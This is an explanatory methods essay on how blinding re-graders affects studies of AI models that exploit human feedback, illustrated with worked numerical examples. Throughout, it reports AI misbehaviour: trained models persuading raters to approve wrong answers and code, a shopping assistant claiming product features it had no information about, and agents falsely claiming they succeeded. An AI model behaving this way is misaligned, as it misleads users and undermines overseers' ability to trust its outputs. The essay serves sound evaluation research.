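The index is 1 if every guess was right, −1 if every guess was wrong, and about 0 if the guesses were random. If the 100 answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.52, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

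Even so, an index of 0.35 doesn't prove that the re-graders recognised the model's work, because people who suspect AI everywhere will be right about most of a model's programs. The team also needs the index for programs that people wrote. If the re-graders again answer "model" 60 times, "person" 25 times and "don't know" 15 times, that index is (25 − 60)/100 = −0.35. The two indices then add up to zero, so the guesses had nothing to do with the real source. If the index for the human-written programs is 0.30 instead, the re-graders were right more often than wrong about both kinds, and the blinding has failed.

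The index can also be high when the source had no effect on the grades. A re-grader might find a strange bug, mark the program wrong, and only then conclude that a model wrote it. Asking re-graders the reason for each guess helps separate such cases from recognition by style. It is better to ask these questions after the whole batch is finished, because a re-grader who expects them after every program will start looking for signs of AI.

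Asking re-graders to identify the source is also useful when the source is shown to them. In *Label Over Logic?*, only 82% of participants correctly identified the source condition they had been given. If some re-graders don't notice or don't believe a label, comparing labelled with unlabelled work will underestimate the label's effect on those who notice and believe it.

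## Blinding in studies of models that exploit human feedback

Studies of feedback exploitation compare raters' approvals with gold labels to test whether a model trained on human approval gets approval for wrong outputs. Knowing an output's source can bias the raters, and seeing their approvals can bias the people who assign the gold labels.

### The original protocol

Wen and colleagues avoided the second problem by basing their gold labels on existing datasets, whose creators could not have seen the raters' verdicts. The correct answers to the reading questions came from QuALITY. The programming problems came from APPS, which has 34 tests per problem on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

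The researchers hid whether an output came from the model before or after training, assigned problems at random, and never gave a rater the same question twice. They avoided repeats because people may judge a question better the second time. This also helps the blinding, since a rater who saw both models answer the same question could compare the answers.

For each reading question, the raters saw which of two answers the model had picked and its argument for that answer, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had to see the model's choice and argument because the study was measuring how persuasive the model was. Some raters may have anchored on the model's answer, but that should raise approvals of wrong answers for both models being compared, so the difference between the models should mostly come from their arguments.

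The researchers also screened the raters before the main experiment. They hired 45 people for the reading task, had each judge ten arguments, and kept 35 after dropping those with very low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. Without this screening, the study would probably have found more approvals of wrong answers, though not necessarily a larger increase after training.

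In one version of the reading task, the wrongful approval rate rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after. On programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The researchers calculated these rates only on problems that both models got wrong, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different problems.

Some raters might still have noticed two styles. The trained model's wrong programs were more complex and had fewer helper functions. Ten raters judged 250 programs from each model, so each rater saw about 50 programs if each program had one rater. Wen and colleagues don't report asking the raters to guess the source, so we can't calculate Bang's blinding index. But a rater who noticed two styles still wouldn't know which belonged to the trained model. Raters also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for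 them, so less checking doesn't explain why they approved more of them.

Blinding the raters doesn't correct errors in training. The critique on ICLR Blogposts estimates that the code shortened the stories so much that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the stories. The critics repeated the training with the full stories and a newer language model in one setting, though not the one that produced the 41.0% and 65.1%. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had barely changed in the original study. The raters may therefore have measured correctly how misleading the trained model was, even if ordinary training rarely produces such a model.

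### Raters who later learn the truth

*RLHS* (2025) tests whether training models on ratings that take later consequences into account makes them less misleading. In its human experiment, 200 participants used a shopping chatbot to look for a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model trained on immediate ratings or to one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone gave a second rating.

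| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second satisfaction rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share of buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The main account of the experiment doesn't report whether participants knew which model they were using. Knowing probably wouldn't explain the result, because participants who favoured one model for its name should have rated it higher from the start, and the first ratings were almost equal. Each participant also seems to have used only one model, so a technical label would have meant little to them. The product's listed features determined whether it met the requirement, so this assessment didn't depend on an expert's opinion that could be swayed.

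### When an AI judge grades first

Many newer studies use a language model or another program to label outputs, then ask people to check a sample. The automatic label is the first-round label, and the human re-graders may or may not see it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, ran this check both ways. They studied whether training on human feedback makes a model indifferent to the truth. After training, for example, a shopping assistant with no information about a feature claimed that the product had it in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9% before. They also used an AI judge to look for four kinds of misleading language in other conversations, and recruited people to check its labels.

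In the main check, ten people judged each of 30 conversations for each kind of language, without seeing the judge's verdict. In a follow-up, 300 other participants saw the judge's verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. The table shows how often the majority agreed with the judge.

| | Judge's verdict hidden | Judge's verdict and reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 70.0% | 100% |
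| Paltering (true statements meant to mislead) | 70.0% | 100% |
| Unverified claims | 90.0% | 100% |
| Weasel words (vague qualifiers) | 83.3% | 100% |

The majority disagreed with the judge in 26 of 120 cases when the verdict was hidden and in none when it was visible, which would be a copying rate of 1. That rate overstates the influence on individuals, because taking a majority hides the 4% to 11% of individual answers in the follow-up that still disagreed. The question had also changed, from whether the conversation contained weasel words to whether the judge's assessment was right, and people may have noticed phrases they had missed by reading the judge's reasoning.

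Liang and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring probably influenced the follow-up, which they present as a test of whether people find the judge's explanations acceptable. That seems fair, but a 100% figure could easily mislead someone who doesn't know that participants had seen the answer. The main check is also imperfect, because people who judged independently barely agreed with each other, which makes their majority an unreliable gold label.

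Seeing a verdict doesn't always produce near-unanimous agreement. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception among AI agents, 247 annotators first answered yes-or-no questions about transcripts, and 75% of their answers matched an automatic scorer's. They then saw the scorer's individual findings, each with the quoted text and its label, and judged between 76% and 89% of them correct, depending on the type. They rejected almost a quarter of the findings about persuasion. The results of the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because the second covered only what the scorer had flagged, not what it had missed.

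Some studies hide the source but show the verdict. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes its check as blind, and its annotators didn't know which model had written a message or which classifier had labelled it. But they had to see the label to judge whether it was correct. They accepted 86.3% of the labels on messages from GPT models and 88.3% on messages from Gemini models. Hiding the names makes that comparison fairer, but seeing the labels could have inflated both figures.

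In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), an annotator labelled 100 items without seeing the AI judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 97. This is better evidence than 97% agreement with visible labels would be, but the task was to decide whether a model had mentioned a misleading cue, which was probably easier than spotting weasel words.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies AI agents that claim success on tasks they have failed. Annotators labeled each case before seeing the automatic label, and they agreed with it on 91.5% of 200 cases. The sample excluded cases that the automatic method had labeled ambiguous, so agreement on all cases would probably be lower.

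This order works only if the software keeps the first answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between texts, then sometimes presented the text they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Annotators who have to recall their original label after seeing the judge's may therefore misremember it without realising.

Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the training labels halved the reward signal but left the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer almost unchanged. If raters copied enough wrong labels into the training data, developers who relied on this usual accuracy check might not notice.

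### Hiding the model, the condition and the judge's label

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough blinding, although it studies a different problem. It develops a defence that makes models refuse harmful spoken requests. An AI judge decided whether each response was safe, and human annotators checked 500 responses from five models, with and without the defence. The annotators didn't know which model had produced a response, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

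| | Judge said safe | Judge said unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators said safe | 271 | 43 |
| Annotators said unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The annotators and the judge agreed on 90.8% of responses. Of the 46 disagreements, 43 were false alarms by the judge, and in all 43 the model had refused the request and then added related but harmless content, such as advice on preventing the crime. If the annotators had seen the judge's labels and copied them 30% of the time, they would have found only about 30 of these false alarms. Agreement would have risen to 93.6%, and the judge's main fault would have been harder to see.

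Hiding the condition from annotators protects the comparison between the defended and undefended models. If annotators knew that the defence was on, they might judge borderline responses more leniently. The blinding may be incomplete, however, because the defended models refuse more often, so a refusal can hint that the defence is on.

Lin and colleagues conclude that their results, if anything, underestimate how much the defence helps, because the judge exaggerates the danger. That holds only if false alarms are more common with the defence on. This is plausible, because the false alarms follow refusals, but the table combines both conditions and so doesn't show whether it is true.

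### Maintainers who knew that the code had passed

In March 2026, METR published a study that resembles the programmer's task. METR examined whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough for maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and 47 written by people. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, only that some came from people.

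But METR did tell the maintainers that the changes had passed an automatic grader built from tests, so they knew the first verdict even though the source of the changes was hidden. They couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks on these old versions of the code, so without the verdict they would have known less than they normally do.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, all of which the projects had previously accepted. METR used this figure to adjust for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions and found that they would still reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. If knowing about the tests made the maintainers less critical, the true rejection rate is higher.

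The adjustment wouldn't cancel this out. Suppose maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes and 68% of human-written ones, which gives the model an adjusted score of 50%. If seeing that the changes had passed the tests turned a hypothetical 15% of rejections into acceptances, then without that information maintainers would have accepted about 22% of the model's changes and 62% of the human-written ones, for an adjusted score of 36%. Every change in the main analysis had passed, so the study can't show how much the information mattered. It may have mattered little, because many rejections were about code quality, which tests don't measure.

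METR also doesn't claim that the source stayed hidden. AI-written code can have a recognisable style, and maintainers might have remembered changes that their own projects had accepted. If they graded those changes more leniently, the 68% is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

### What each study hid

In the table, "not stated" means that the description of the human grading doesn't mention the point. The source may still have been hidden.

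| Study | Source of the output | Earlier verdict on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Hidden | None, because raters went first |
| *RLHS* | Not stated | None, because participants went first |
| Liang and colleagues, main check | Not stated | Hidden |
| Liang and colleagues, follow-up | Not stated | Visible, with reasoning |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | Hidden | Visible |
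| *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* | Not stated | Hidden |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Not stated | Hidden until the annotator had answered |
| Lin and colleagues | Hidden | Hidden |
| METR | Hidden | Visible |

Readers can't tell from the word "blind" alone which of these cues a study hid. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), for instance, reports "blind audits" in which annotators agreed with an automatic detector on 80 of 97 outputs. This agreement is useful evidence about the detector if the annotators couldn't see its labels, but weaker evidence if only the model's name was hidden.

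### How copying changes the wrongful approval rate

Suppose a team wants to repeat the programming experiment on problems that have no tests, so its gold labels must come from re-graders. An old model and a new model each write 500 correct and 500 wrong programs. Students approve 450 of each model's correct programs, 200 of the old model's wrong programs and 325 of the new model's wrong programs. The true wrongful approval rates are therefore 40% for the old model and 65% for the new one.

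Re-graders then label every program, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they can't see the students' verdicts, the old model's figures work out like this:

1. Of the 200 wrong programs that students approved, re-graders label 180 as wrong.
2. Of the 450 correct programs that students approved, they mistakenly label 45 as wrong. The team therefore counts 180 + 45 = 225 wrongful approvals.
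3. Students rejected 300 wrong programs and 50 correct ones. Re-graders label 270 of the former and 5 of the latter as wrong, which makes 275.
4. The measured rate is 225 / (225 + 275) = 45.0%.

The same steps give 67.5% for the new model. Both rates are too high, mainly because re-graders wrongly fail some correct programs that students had approved.

Now suppose that re-graders can see the students' verdicts, with a copying rate of 0.3. Of the old model's 225 apparent wrongful approvals, 67.5 disappear because the re-grader copies the student's "correct". Blinded re-graders would have labelled 75 of the rejected programs as correct, but 22.5 of those now become "wrong" because the re-grader copies the rejection. The fractional counts are averages over many repetitions. The measured rate is then 157.5 / (157.5 + 297.5) = 34.6%.

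| | Approved by students, labelled wrong | Rejected by students, labelled wrong | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, blinded | 225 | 275 | 45.0% |
| New model, blinded | 337.5 | 162.5 | 67.5% |
| Old model, c = 0.3 | 157.5 | 297.5 | 34.6% |
| New model, c = 0.3 | 236.25 | 181.25 | 56.6% |
| New model, c = 0.1 | 303.75 | 168.75 | 64.3% |

Copying the first verdicts lowers both rates by about ten points but barely affects the gap between the models, which is 22.5 points with blinding and 22.0 without. The true gap is 25. A team that only wants to know whether training made the model more misleading might therefore still get a usable answer if it shows re-graders the verdicts, as long as they copy equally for both models.

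The blinded rates have another advantage, which is that the team can correct them. If re-graders mislabel a share e of programs, and label L out of N programs as wrong, then the true number of wrong programs is

(L − e × N) / (1 − 2e)

Students approved 650 of the old model's programs, and re-graders labelled 225 of those as wrong, so the corrected number of wrong programs among them is (225 − 65) / 0.8 = 200. For all 1,000 programs, it is (500 − 100) / 0.8 = 500. The corrected rate is therefore 200 / 500 = 40%, which is right. Applying the same correction to the labels from re-graders who copied gives 26%, which is further from the true rate than their uncorrected rate of 34.6%, because the formula doesn't account for copying.

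### What a leak would do

The gap becomes unreliable if re-graders can also tell which model wrote a program. Suppose they distrust the new model and think harder before accepting a student's approval of its work, so c falls to 0.1 for the new model but stays at 0.3 for the old one. The new model's measured rate is then 64.3%, which is almost exactly right, but the measured gap grows from 22.0 to 29.7 points, nearly five points more than the true gap.

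A leak could also hide most of the increase. If re-graders trusted the new model and c rose to 0.5, its measured rate would be 46.6%, only 12 points above the old model's. If both models instead had a true rate of 40%, copying rates of 0.3 for the old model and 0.1 for the new one would give measured rates of 34.6% and 41.8%, and the team would wrongly report that training had made the model more misleading.

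Nobody would spot such a leak from the rates alone, because in a study with about 100 wrong outputs per model, the gap has a standard error of about seven points, as large as the false increase in this example. To detect it, the team would have to ask re-graders to guess the source, or hide the students' verdicts from a random half of the re-graders and compare copying rates for the two models.

The same leak would do less damage in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Raters who recognised the trained model might approve more or fewer of its outputs, but the gold labels wouldn't change, because the answers and tests were already fixed.

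These calculations assume that re-graders make mistakes equally often on both models, that their mistakes are unrelated to the students' mistakes, and that they copy approvals as readily as rejections. The second assumption is the most doubtful because the trained model in the original study wrote less readable programs, which both experts and students may misjudge.

Suppose that blinded re-graders miss 100 of the new model's 500 wrong programs, and that the students also approved all 100. The re-graders still wrongly fail 10% of the correct programs. The measured rate is then 270 / 450 = 60.0%, and the gap between the models shrinks from 22.5 to 15 points, even though the re-graders saw neither the verdicts nor the models' names. Better blinding can't fix this, so the re-graders need more time or better tests.
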